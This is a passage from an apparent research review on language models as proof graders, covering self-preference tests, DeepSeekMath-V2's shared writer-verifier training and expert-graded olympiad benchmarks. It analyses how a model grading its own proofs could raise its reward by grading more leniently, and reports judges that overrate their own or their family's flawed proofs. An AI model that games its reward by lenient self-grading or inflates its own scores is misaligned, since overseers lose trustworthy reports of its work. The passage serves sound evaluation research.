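GPT-4 also misjudged answers written by other models. Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, written by two weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and showed each pair in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. It made this mistake even on a question it could solve when asked directly, because the answers it was judging misled it. Reasoning step by step cut the failures to 6, and a reference solution cut them to 3. If GPT-4 had written the wrong answers itself, a study of self-preference would probably have counted these failures as favouritism.

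*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests for this with a matched control. Take a problem that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right. The researchers first measure the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the opponent's correct one. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same problem by another model, keep the opponent's answer, and ask the judge again. The problem is just as hard, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to prefer. The difference is the part that authorship might explain:

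excess = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

If several other models got the problem wrong, the researchers average over them. On tasks without an answer key, an answer counts as wrong if outside models judged it worse than the opponent's. The researchers then use a paired t-test to check whether the average excess is above zero. They applied the control to four earlier studies of self-preference, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons.

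The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the number of wrong or inferior answers each row is based on. The fourth column is the difference between the other two.

| Task | Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's | Excess | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
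| Knowledge (MMLU) | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 | 145 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8 | 15.5 | +10.3 | 45 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | GPT-4 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

On average, the control removed 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. On mathematics, seven of the eleven judges voted for another model's wrong answer at least as readily as for their own. The last row repeats the summary experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured itself, and with the control that preference reversed.

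The 89.6 per cent reduction depends on counting every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference at the start. By this measure, a judge that guesses at random begins at 50 per cent and ends at zero, a reduction of 100 per cent, even though it has no self-preference. Averaging also hides differences between judges. The average reduction on mathematics was 98.8 per cent, but Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its original figure. Judges with a negative excess offset this because they count as reductions of more than 100 per cent.

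The control also depends on how closely the substitute matches the judge's own answer in quality. Two summaries can both be worse than the opponent's without being equally bad. GPT-4's summaries were compared with substitutes from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so its excess of −17.8 may partly reflect the newer models' better writing. On mathematics the match is closer, because both answers are wrong. The researchers also repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only substitutes from models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. Leaving out models from the judge's own family raised the average excess only from 2.0 to 2.3 points.

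Their last piece of evidence is less convincing. They measured how undecided each vote was by its entropy, which is highest when the judge gives each answer a probability of one half. Judges were about as undecided over their own wrong answers as over other models' (a correlation of 0.85), which the researchers take as a sign that narcissism is not driving the votes. But entropy does not show which answer the judge preferred. A judge that votes for its own wrong answers with probability 0.7 and for other models' wrong answers with probability 0.3 has the same entropy in both cases, even though it very strongly prefers its own.

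### The bias that survives

Self-preference still appeared in the matched control, most consistently in the Qwen models, and larger models tended to show more of it. Larger models showed less bias in *Beyond the Surface*, but that study looks at all of a model's answers, and a large model's answers are usually good. The matched control looks only at answers that were wrong or inferior. A strong model can therefore be a fair judge overall and still be hard to convince when it has made a mistake. For proofs, the matched control's result matters more, because a verifier's main job is to find mistakes.

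The judge may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself but notice some of those in another model's wrong answers. This could explain the remaining excess without any effect of authorship. The check with identical wrong answers only partly rules this out, since two solutions can reach the same wrong number through different reasoning.

Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably remove the excess either. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, it lowered the rate at which judges preferred their own wrong answers, but the results with the matched control were inconsistent, and the Qwen models' excess tended to rise. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps a judge spot mistakes in all answers, but does not always help more with its own.

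Even if the whole effect were uncertainty, the judge would still be a poor source of reward. Suppose a generator writes 100 proofs, of which 10 are sound, and the judge accepts every sound proof and 40 per cent of the flawed ones, whoever wrote them. This judge does not favour its own work, yet 36 of the 46 proofs it accepts are flawed. Training on its verdicts would reward flawed proofs more than three times as often as sound ones.

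The cause of the preference matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If a judge overrates a proof because the judge wrote it, a different judge of the same ability will do better. If the judge overrates the proof because it cannot find the error, a different judge helps only if it can find errors that the first one misses, and a reference solution or more time to reason may help more.

### A clean test on proofs

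The matched control could be adapted to proofs, but several parts of it would be harder than with short answers. It would first need a gold label from people, ideally several experts per proof with a published rate of disagreement. A formal checker cannot replace them because it checks only a translation of the proof, and a panel of other language models cannot because they may all miss the same error.

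Every judge should then grade every proof with the model names removed, so that its scores for its own flawed proofs can be compared with its scores for other models' flawed proofs of the same problem. The compared proofs should have the same expert score and, where possible, the same type of error, because a gap in one lemma is not equivalent to a false claim in another, even if both lose two points. The test should also include sound proofs, since a judge could favour itself by accepting its own correct work more readily.

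The comparison should also hold the proof fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues did this for medical answers, using rubric scores as well as ranks. Rubric scores are closer to the marks out of seven that proof graders give. Replacing their panel of outside models with experts would remove the design's main weakness.

Most of the evidence above comes from judges that compare pairs of answers and give immediate verdicts. An experiment should instead have the verifier grade one proof at a time and reason as long as it would in training. Separating authorship from familiarity would also require recording how predictable each proof is to each judge, as *Who Judges Matters* does for general answers, and having the judges grade neutral rewordings whose mathematics an expert has checked.

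Finally, the test needs enough flawed proofs. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess on mathematics is based on 20 wrong answers, and stronger generators make fewer mistakes on any fixed set of problems. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, takes nearly 400 flawed proofs from each source, or somewhat fewer if the matching is close. With ten models, experts would have to grade up to 4,000 flawed proofs, as well as the sound proofs they read while looking for them.

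## The case for training one model to write and grade proofs

The third position is that language models often judge their own proofs poorly, but that training can correct this. Shao and colleagues, who built DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), met the problem when they asked a generator they were training to write a proof and review it in the same answer. It tended to declare the proof correct even when a dedicated verifier easily found flaws. The generator could repair a proof when given the verifier's list of errors, but it did not look for errors as strictly as the verifier did.

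This observation fits both of the other positions. Unlike the generator, the verifier had practised grading and read the finished proof without the reasoning behind it. Either difference could explain the result, and Shao and colleagues report no error rates that would show which one does. They had been rewarding the generator only for good proofs, and they responded by rewarding it for accurate reviews as well.

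A model that writes proofs, grades them and learns from the grades can raise its reward by writing better proofs or by grading more leniently. The case for training one model to do both therefore depends on having something outside the model determine the correct grades. Otherwise, the model may learn to grade more leniently.

### Reasons for sharing weights

The main reason to train one model for both tasks is that avoiding an error and finding one draw on the same ability. For example, a model has to determine whether a limit and an integral can be exchanged both when it writes that step and when it grades it. Shao and colleagues want the generator to learn the verifier's standards so that it can keep revising a proof until it finds nothing left to fix. A generator that only receives scores has to learn those standards by trial and error.

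Some evidence suggests that a model's ability to grade proofs changes as it learns to write them. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra by reinforcement learning to write proofs, with no reward for reviewing them. They then tested it as a verifier on 300 proofs labelled by a jury of three models from other developers, accepting a proof only if eight separate readings all gave it full marks. The trained model accepted 12 per cent of the flawed proofs, down from 32 per cent before this training, but rejected 64 per cent of the sound ones, up from 23 per cent. Learning to write proofs made the model a much stricter grader, but not clearly better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

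Sharing weights should also save money, although Shao and colleagues do not make this argument. A developer trains, stores and runs one set of weights instead of two, and any machine can switch between writing and checking proofs as needed. The saving may be modest. In the reinforcement learning run by Moshkov and colleagues, the judge occupied 16 of the 272 machines. The saving is large when the separate verifier would be much bigger than the generator.

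The remaining reason concerns open problems, where the verifier must grade without aids. Shao and colleagues point out that people can find errors in a proof without knowing a correct one, and that a proof becomes more credible as more attempts to find errors in it fail. Those failed attempts add credibility only with respect to errors that the verifier sometimes catches. Both claims also support using a separate verifier that works without references. Sharing weights has the particular advantage of letting the generator check its work partway through a long attempt, before there is a finished proof for another model to read.

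### How the weights pass between the roles

DeepSeek trained the verifier first and the generator second, then repeated the cycle:

1. A variant of DeepSeek's general reasoning model wrote proofs for competition problems, drawn from a pool of 17,503, and revised them over several rounds. Experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

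2. Another DeepSeek model, fine-tuned on reasoning about mathematics and code, learned to grade these proofs. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the model gave it s′, the model's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided that it also listed the proof's errors in the required format.

3. The generator started from the verifier's checkpoint, so it began with whatever the verifier had learned about errors. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for writing proofs.

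4. DeepSeek combined both abilities in one checkpoint through rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on those of its own outputs that pass a filter. From the second iteration onwards, the verifier started from this combined checkpoint.

During training, then, the generator learns from grades given by a closely related model. A single set of weights both writes and grades proofs only in the finished system.

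Several things tie the grades to a standard outside the generator. The experts' scores are the most direct, but a verifier rewarded only for matching them could give a flawed proof the right low score for invented reasons. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the errors listed in a critique exist and justify its score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. For later proofs, DeepSeek automated the labels. The verifier read each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every critique that reported an error several times. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score passed this check, the proof got that score. If no reported error was confirmed, the proof got 1. Otherwise, DeepSeek discarded it or sent it to experts. These automatic labels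 replaced human ones entirely in the last two iterations. The generator also had to review its own proof, and its reward was 0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (how closely its self-assigned score matched the verifier's) × (the meta-verifier's rating of its review).

Under this reward, a generator that writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect earns nothing, while one that writes the same proof and describes its flaws accurately earns 0.24. A proof with minor gaps earns 0.62 with an accurate review and at most 0.50 if the generator calls it perfect. A sound proof with an accurate review earns the full 1. The reward therefore encourages accurate reviews in every case, but a bad proof with an accurate review never earns more than a good proof.

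The reward counts a self-score as accurate if it agrees with the verifier, and this is its weak point. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1. A generator that spots the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect can earn 1. The reward therefore trains the generator to be as strict as the verifier and penalises it for being stricter. This makes the labels crucial, and in the last two iterations they came from models that experts had trained rather than from experts. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they do not give an agreement rate.

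### What the verifier scored and what experts scored

DeepSeek's verifier graded some of the published results, and human experts graded others. In one comparison graded by the verifier, DeepSeekMath-V2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote eight proofs for each of 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. The verifier graded each proof eight times, and the majority verdict counted. DeepSeekMath-V2 came first in all five areas of mathematics, but it had been trained to satisfy this verifier and the other two models had not. Its lead could come from better proofs, a style the verifier favours or errors the verifier misses, and the scores cannot separate these causes.

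The verifier is more informative when it compares proofs by the same model. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the generator made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each attempt up to seven times in response to its own reviews. The average score the verifier gave rose with the number of revisions. When the generator used its own scores to pick its best attempt, the verifier rated that attempt well above the average. This shows that the generator had learned to predict the verifier's scores, as it was rewarded for doing, but not that those scores were correct.

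The quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after DeepSeek added the meta-verifier to its reward. These figures are the meta-verifier's own ratings, and the accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change.

For the competition results, DeepSeek used a much larger search. The final generator wrote 64 proofs of a problem and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before any revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight reviews, preferring reviews that reported errors, and wrote a revised proof for every proof-review pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. One model did all of this work, and mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs.

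The experts judged the model's solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO to be complete, which is worth 35 of 42 points. The model also solved four of six problems on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the top human score was 90. All three contests took place before the model's release, so its training data could have included published solutions.

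Expert grades show that the system can write correct proofs and that its own reviews led it to them. They do not show that sharing weights helped, because DeepSeek did not run the same search with an unrelated verifier. They also provide little evidence about false positives. According to Shao and colleagues, all the fully solved problems passed the 64 reviews, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its proof. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests, so only four proofs could show whether it recognises its own failures, and it may have missed the flaws in at least one of those.

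IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, gives a broader comparison. DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored DeepMind's gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half. DeepSeek's experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2 using the benchmark's guidelines, while the scores for the other models came from the benchmark's creators. Small differences in score may therefore reflect differences in grading.

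### One model in two conversations

A model may not need special training to check its own proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without further training. In each run, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs.

The model first drafts a solution under instructions that put rigour above reaching an answer, then tries to improve the draft. A new prompt, containing only the problem and the solution, instructs it to act as a verifier and not to repair anything. The verifier checks the solution step by step and classifies each problem as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logic, so the verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks the independent parts. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion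 may be true but whose argument is incomplete, so the verifier assumes the conclusion and continues. An optional pass removes problems that were flagged by mistake. The model then revises the solution and repeats the cycle until a solution passes all five readings or the model abandons the attempt.

Huang and Yang report correct solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had tested the same models with a simpler form of self-grading. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and sent the one it judged best to human graders. GPT-5 scored 38.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6 and Grok-4 21.4.

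The difference overstates the benefit of self-checking. Huang and Yang name no outside grader for their five solutions, but they print the proofs in full for readers to check. The repeated passes also gave the models more time to think. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first draft almost always used all 32,768 reasoning tokens allowed per answer.

MathArena then ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, which would have placed it third among 434 human competitors. The model alone scored 57.7 per cent, equivalent to 92nd place. This result deals with the doubt about grading but not the doubt about thinking time, because the pipeline still used far more computation than the model alone.

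These results suggest that the context in which a model reviews its proof explains part of DeepSeek's original observation. DeepSeek's generator reviewed its proof in the same answer and found too little wrong with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its proofs under a separate prompt and found enough problems to improve them greatly. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, and Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's accuracy. After long use, they had the impression that it seldom missed critical errors and that a few more readings would very probably catch any it did miss. They do not claim that using a single model is best, and they propose combining different models because one may catch a subtle error that another misses.

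### Proof models in 2026

Several later models write and check proofs with the same weights, but their developers did not all follow DeepSeek's training method. DeepSeek reused it in one case, for a variant called Speciale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how Speciale's broader reasoning training included the proof data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2. Speciale scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems. For the newer V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains and then distilled them into one model. Such a model could both write and grade proofs, but that description does not establish how DeepSeek graded proofs during training.

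In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters. It first learned from worked examples by Speciale, including reviews and repairs of proofs. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, a separate model, DeepSeekMath-V2, read each proof SU-01 wrote and gave it a reward of 1 or 0. After training, SU-01 writes, reviews and repairs its own proofs in a loop modelled on Huang and Yang's.

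With this loop, SU-01 scored 35 of 42 on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad. The best human score on the US olympiad was also 35. Without the loop, SU-01 scored 21 on the IMO and 15 on the US olympiad. The size of the gain is uncertain because human experts graded the proofs from the loop, while an automatic grader scored the single attempts made without it.

The compute argument for self-review is strongest for a small model such as SU-01. On the US olympiad, SU-01's first drafts had a median length of 106,000 tokens and its reviews 28,700. SU-01 activates about 3 billion parameters for each token, and Speciale about 37 billion. If compute per token is proportional to the number of active parameters, one review of that length by a model of Speciale's size would take as much compute as 350,000 of SU-01's tokens, more than three times the compute for the draft. A small model that can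 review its own proofs avoids this and could use the saved compute for more attempts.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used only examples to teach a 30-billion-parameter model to write and check proofs. The model was fine-tuned on about 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of checking them, all generated by Speciale. Later reinforcement learning covered areas such as instruction following, tool use and programming, but had no stage for proofs, so the model's own grades could not distort a proof reward. The model scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO while checking its own work. A former IMO gold medallist who co-wrote the paper graded five of the problems. A language model with a reference solution and a marking scheme graded the other, whose long coordinate calculations would have been hard for a person to verify.

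The most direct evidence on self-grading comes from Moshkov and colleagues, who had a single checkpoint write, check and repair proofs. They did this with three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 olympiad problems, 20 of which had never been published. The first was the released model. The second was trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, using DeepSeek's reward without its self-review part. The third was fine-tuned on 414,890 examples, more than half of which involved checking proofs. A checkpoint accepted its own proof only if 64 readings produced at least 60 usable verdicts and all of them gave full marks.

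The outside jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then scored each proof out of 7. If the scores were far apart, the jury graded the proof a second time. The lowest score counted. The third column gives the jury's points for the accepted proofs out of the maximum possible. The last column also counts the best available proof for each problem where the system accepted none.

| System | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury points for accepted proofs | Jury points for all 30 problems (of 210) |
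|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 23 | 145 of 161 | 162 |
| Trained to write proofs | 23 | 152 of 161 | 180 |
| Fine-tuned on writing and checking | 21 | 147 of 147 | 165 |
| All three together | 25 | 167 of 175 | 188 |

When the fine-tuned version accepted one of its own proofs, the jury always gave that proof full marks. The released model, under the same strict rule, accepted proofs that lost 16 points. This fits the case for one model, since the version with the most practice at checking made no visible mistakes in accepting its own work. But that version was also the least likely to accept any proof, and the result covers only 21 proofs. The three versions together scored highest overall, but that run was not matched to the others for computing power, so it does not show that separate weights raised the score.

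The outside jury can also be wrong. Moshkov and colleagues entered the combined system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points, one more than a gold medal required. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own verifiers and the jury, which graded the proofs after the contest, both estimated a total of about 32, giving too much credit to the same two proofs. The jury's models came from other developers, so favouring their own work cannot explain their mistake.

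## Do graders overrate proofs from their own family?

Testing whether judges are more generous to proofs from their own developer's models requires proofs that both the judges and human experts have graded. Three collections meet this requirement: solutions to the 2025 US olympiad, solutions to the 2026 US olympiad, and a set of university-level proofs. Judges were usually too generous in all three, so family bias would mean being even more generous to their own family's proofs.

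### The 2025 US olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, mostly within hours of their release. Each model attempted every problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions. Four graders, all former national IMO team members or finalists in team selection, marked the solutions out of seven, with two working independently on each problem. The olympiad publishes no marking schemes, so the team wrote its own from solutions it had found on mathematics forums and checked. The graders did not know which model wrote each solution, except that they could partly identify the five models tested later. The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points, and seven averaged 2.0 or less.

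Petrov and colleagues then asked three models, o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, to grade the same solutions. Each judge received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded solution. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave every model far too many points. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points on average, about 22 times the experts' average of 0.9. o4-mini's scores were much closer to the experts', but it seemed to favour models from OpenAI, its own developer.

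Petrov and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each solution. They compared the average excess for the four OpenAI models' solutions with that for the other seven models' solutions, and shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI" 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. They report that o4-mini gave OpenAI's solutions 41.3 per cent more points, Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1 per cent more, and o3-mini gave them 3.7 per cent fewer.

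These percentages differ from the raw gaps, which, calculated from the paper's average scores, are 5.7 points for o4-mini, 4.8 for Claude 3.7 and 1.9 for o3-mini, all in OpenAI's favour. Those gaps are 60, 27 and 10 per cent of each judge's average score. The appendix defines the reported figure as the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps, divided by the judge's average score. But shuffled gaps centre on zero, so that percentile should be positive, and o3-mini's figure is negative. The numbers would make sense if Petrov and colleagues had subtracted the 95th percentile from the observed gap. In that case, 41.3 per cent is a cautious estimate of o4-mini's bias, and o3-mini's negative figure means only that its gap was no larger than chance could produce.

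The shuffling also treats all 264 solutions as independent, although the 24 solutions by one model share a style and a level of skill. A stricter test treats each model as a single unit. Of the 330 ways to pick four of the eleven models, only three produce a gap as large as the one o4-mini showed in favour of OpenAI's four, while 22 produce a gap as large as Claude 3.7's. The gap in o4-mini's grades is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which models were in the study, but Claude 3.7's could be.

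The table uses the same scores to show how each judge scored its own proofs. The excess is the judge's score minus the human score, in points out of 42. The last column uses only models of similar quality, which is easy to define here because the experts' averages fell into two groups, 8.0 to 12.6 and 0.9 to 2.0.

| Judge | Human score for the judge's own proofs | Judge's score for them | Excess on its own proofs | Mean excess on the other ten models | Mean excess on other models of similar quality |
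|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 12.6 | 14.3 |

Each of the three judges overrated its own proofs by 3 to 5 points more than it overrated the average proof by another model. This looks like self-preference.

### Why the 2025 figures do not settle the matter

Part of the gap comes from the quality of the proofs, because a judge can give a worthless proof up to seven points too many but cannot overrate a perfect one. The proofs by o3-mini and Claude 3.7 were among the worst in the study, so a judge that made the same errors whoever wrote the proof would still overrate them heavily. When the comparison is with other weak models, the gap falls from 4.9 to 2.4 points for o3-mini and from 4.3 to 2.6 for Claude 3.7. The proofs by o4-mini were among the better ones, and its gap grows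 from 3.4 to 5.6 points when the comparison is with the other three strong models.

Another part may come from the writing. The human graders found the solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro clear and easy to follow, even though nearly all of them were wrong. Claude 3.7 has no family tie to OpenAI, yet it overrated o1-pro's proofs by 19.8 points, more than its own. Its gap in OpenAI's favour was 4.8 points, nearly as large as o4-mini's and more than twice as large as o3-mini's. If the two OpenAI judges had favoured their family and Claude 3.7 had not, their average gap should have been clearly larger than Claude 3.7's, but it was only 3.8 points.

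Clarity does not fully explain the scores, however. Petrov and colleagues suggest that o3-mini gave low scores to Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking because they presented their work chaotically. But the human graders also called many solutions by QwQ, a Qwen model, chaotic and barely readable, and o3-mini gave QwQ its highest score, 23.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human graders. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to QwQ's simpler solution attempts, which a judge may find easier to follow. They did not test either explanation.

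The strongest sign of a family effect is in o4-mini's grades. It overrated o3-mini's proofs by 10.2 points and o1-pro's by 11.6, but Claude 3.7's, which were about as bad, by only 0.5. It overrated its own proofs by 7.9 points, less than o3-mini's or o1-pro's, so the effect doesn't look like a preference for its own work. The cause could be a familiar style or shared errors, but the scores alone can't show which.

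All of these models are long out of date, and so are the effect sizes. The arithmetic is still useful because the same two complications arise in later studies.

### The 2026 US olympiad

A year later, the MathArena project graded solutions to the 2026 US olympiad with much stronger judges, as described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, and the team revised most of the schemes heavily. Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard format, and the team checked by hand that the mathematics had not changed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded each proof and could run code to check calculations. If their scores were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise, each judge saw all three evaluations and graded again, and the lowest new score counted. Finally, team members reviewed every solution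 by hand.

The three judges were also among the models under test. The published percentages correspond to whole points out of 168, the maximum for four attempts at six problems worth seven points each. The human reviewers gave GPT-5.4 160 points, Gemini 125 and Claude 79. The table shows how many points each judge added to those totals. The figures in brackets are shares of the points the proofs had lost.

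| Judge | GPT-5.4's proofs (8 points lost) | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs (43 lost) | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs (89 lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | +19 (44%) | +32 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1 | +10 (23%) | +20 (22%) |

These grades show little sign that any of the three judges favoured its own work. One judge was accurate. Claude and Gemini clearly inflated their own scores, but they were also lenient with each other's proofs. Gemini added even more points to Claude's proofs than to its own. Claude added twice as many points to its own proofs as to Gemini's, but its own had lost about twice as many, so it restored the same share of lost points in both cases. Gemini restored a somewhat larger share for itself, 44 per cent against 36, but that difference depends on a few points over six problems.

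The result for GPT-5.4 is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Its own proofs lost only 8 points, so it had little opportunity to overrate itself. The human scores were also not independent of the judges, because reviewers could read the judges' explanations while scoring. On the two geometry problems, many solutions contained pages of algebra that would have taken too long to check, so the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every relevant issue. After the review, the totals for these three models differed from the jury's by at most one point. That agreement could mean that the judges were accurate or that the reviewers relied on their objections. The reviewers could therefore have missed an error in one of GPT-5.4's proofs if all three judges had missed it.

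The rewriting also removed much of the wording that might have let a model recognise its own proof, so any remaining bonus would have to come from the mathematics, such as a favourite method or a shared mistake. Because Gemini did all the rewriting, every proof may have looked familiar to it. If judges favour text they find predictable, this could explain why Gemini graded every model's proofs leniently. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that the team ran no experiment to isolate self-preference, because its aim was to produce accurate grades.

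The MathArena team found that small phrasing problems in the marking schemes often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades. A judge that reads an ambiguous scheme more generously than another will give higher scores, whoever wrote the proofs.

### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with expert grades. It uses 272 problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory, at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, reworded to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models wrote a proof of each problem, and 48 experts with doctoral training spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Proofs scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and passed with at least 0.9, which allows for a small oversight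 but not a mathematical error.

Seven models then graded every proof. Their prompt called it a student's solution and did not name the author. Four of the judges came from the same families as the five authors:

- Gemini 3.0 Pro graded its own proofs.
- Claude Opus 4.5 graded proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- GPT-5.2 Pro graded proofs by GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research.
- DeepSeek-V3 graded proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in formal proofs.

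The other three judges, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, had no relatives among the authors.

This design has the main feature of the clean test described earlier, because it holds the proof fixed and changes the judge. Gonzalez and colleagues used it to estimate a family bonus with a regression of roughly this form:

judge's score = judge's strictness + a × (expert score) + family bonus + proof effect + noise

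The number a measures how sensitive the judges are to quality. The proof effect captures anything about a proof that moves all the judges in the same direction, such as clear presentation. Including it removes much of the problem in the 2025 data, where good writing could look like family preference. The table shows each family's estimated bonus on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Judge | Authors in its family | Family bonus | p-value |
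|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.002 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.033 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | −0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research | −0.009 | 0.05 |

Only Gemini's bonus was positive. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly harsher on its relative's proofs than the regression predicts, and the effects for Claude and GPT were close to zero. Gonzalez and colleagues call all four effects negligible. The GPT effect is much smaller than in 2025, when o4-mini's raw gap in favour of OpenAI was 5.7 points out of 42, or about 0.14 on this scale, although Petrov and colleagues did not correct for writing style.

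Gemini was also the only judge that graded its own proofs; the other three graded proofs from other models in their family. A preference for a model's own output, but not its family's, would produce this pattern, and so would something peculiar to Gemini. Gonzalez and colleagues would need more judges that grade their own proofs to tell these explanations apart. *Who Judges Matters* avoids the problem because its judges never score their own output.

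The regression may also have created part of Gemini's bonus. Unlike the one by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, it assumes that all judges are equally sensitive to quality. Gemini's proofs were the best in the study, with an average expert score of 0.91. If Gemini is more sensitive to quality than the average judge, the regression would count its extra credit for good proofs as a family bonus.

If the bonus is real, it may matter more than its size suggests. Gonzalez and colleagues compare it with the judges' errors by subject, which were as high as +0.36 in combinatorics. But Gemini's proofs lost only 0.09 on average, so a bonus of 0.033 would restore more than a third of that. Experts passed 86.4 per cent of the proofs, which left most with little room for a bonus. If the whole bonus went to the 37 or so that failed, it would raise each by about 0.24, enough to lift a proof from 0.75 to a pass.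 Some of it probably went to sound proofs, since a judge can also raise one of those from 0.9 to 1. Even so, the average bonus can be small when a judge is very lenient towards the few flawed proofs. Similarly, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was highly accurate overall but lenient towards its own failed programs.

Comparing the judges' false positive rates on Gemini's flawed proofs would test this, but 37 proofs would allow only a rough estimate.

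### General leniency is larger

In QEDBench, the differences between judges were much larger than any family bonus. The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs, DeepSeek-V3 72.2 per cent, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2 per cent. The false positive rate, which Gonzalez and colleagues call the leniency rate, was 38.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts overall, and 74.8 per cent for Llama.

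These rates mean that the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed, and more than one in four of those that Llama passed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6 per cent of the proofs that the experts failed and rejected 12.3 per cent of those they passed.

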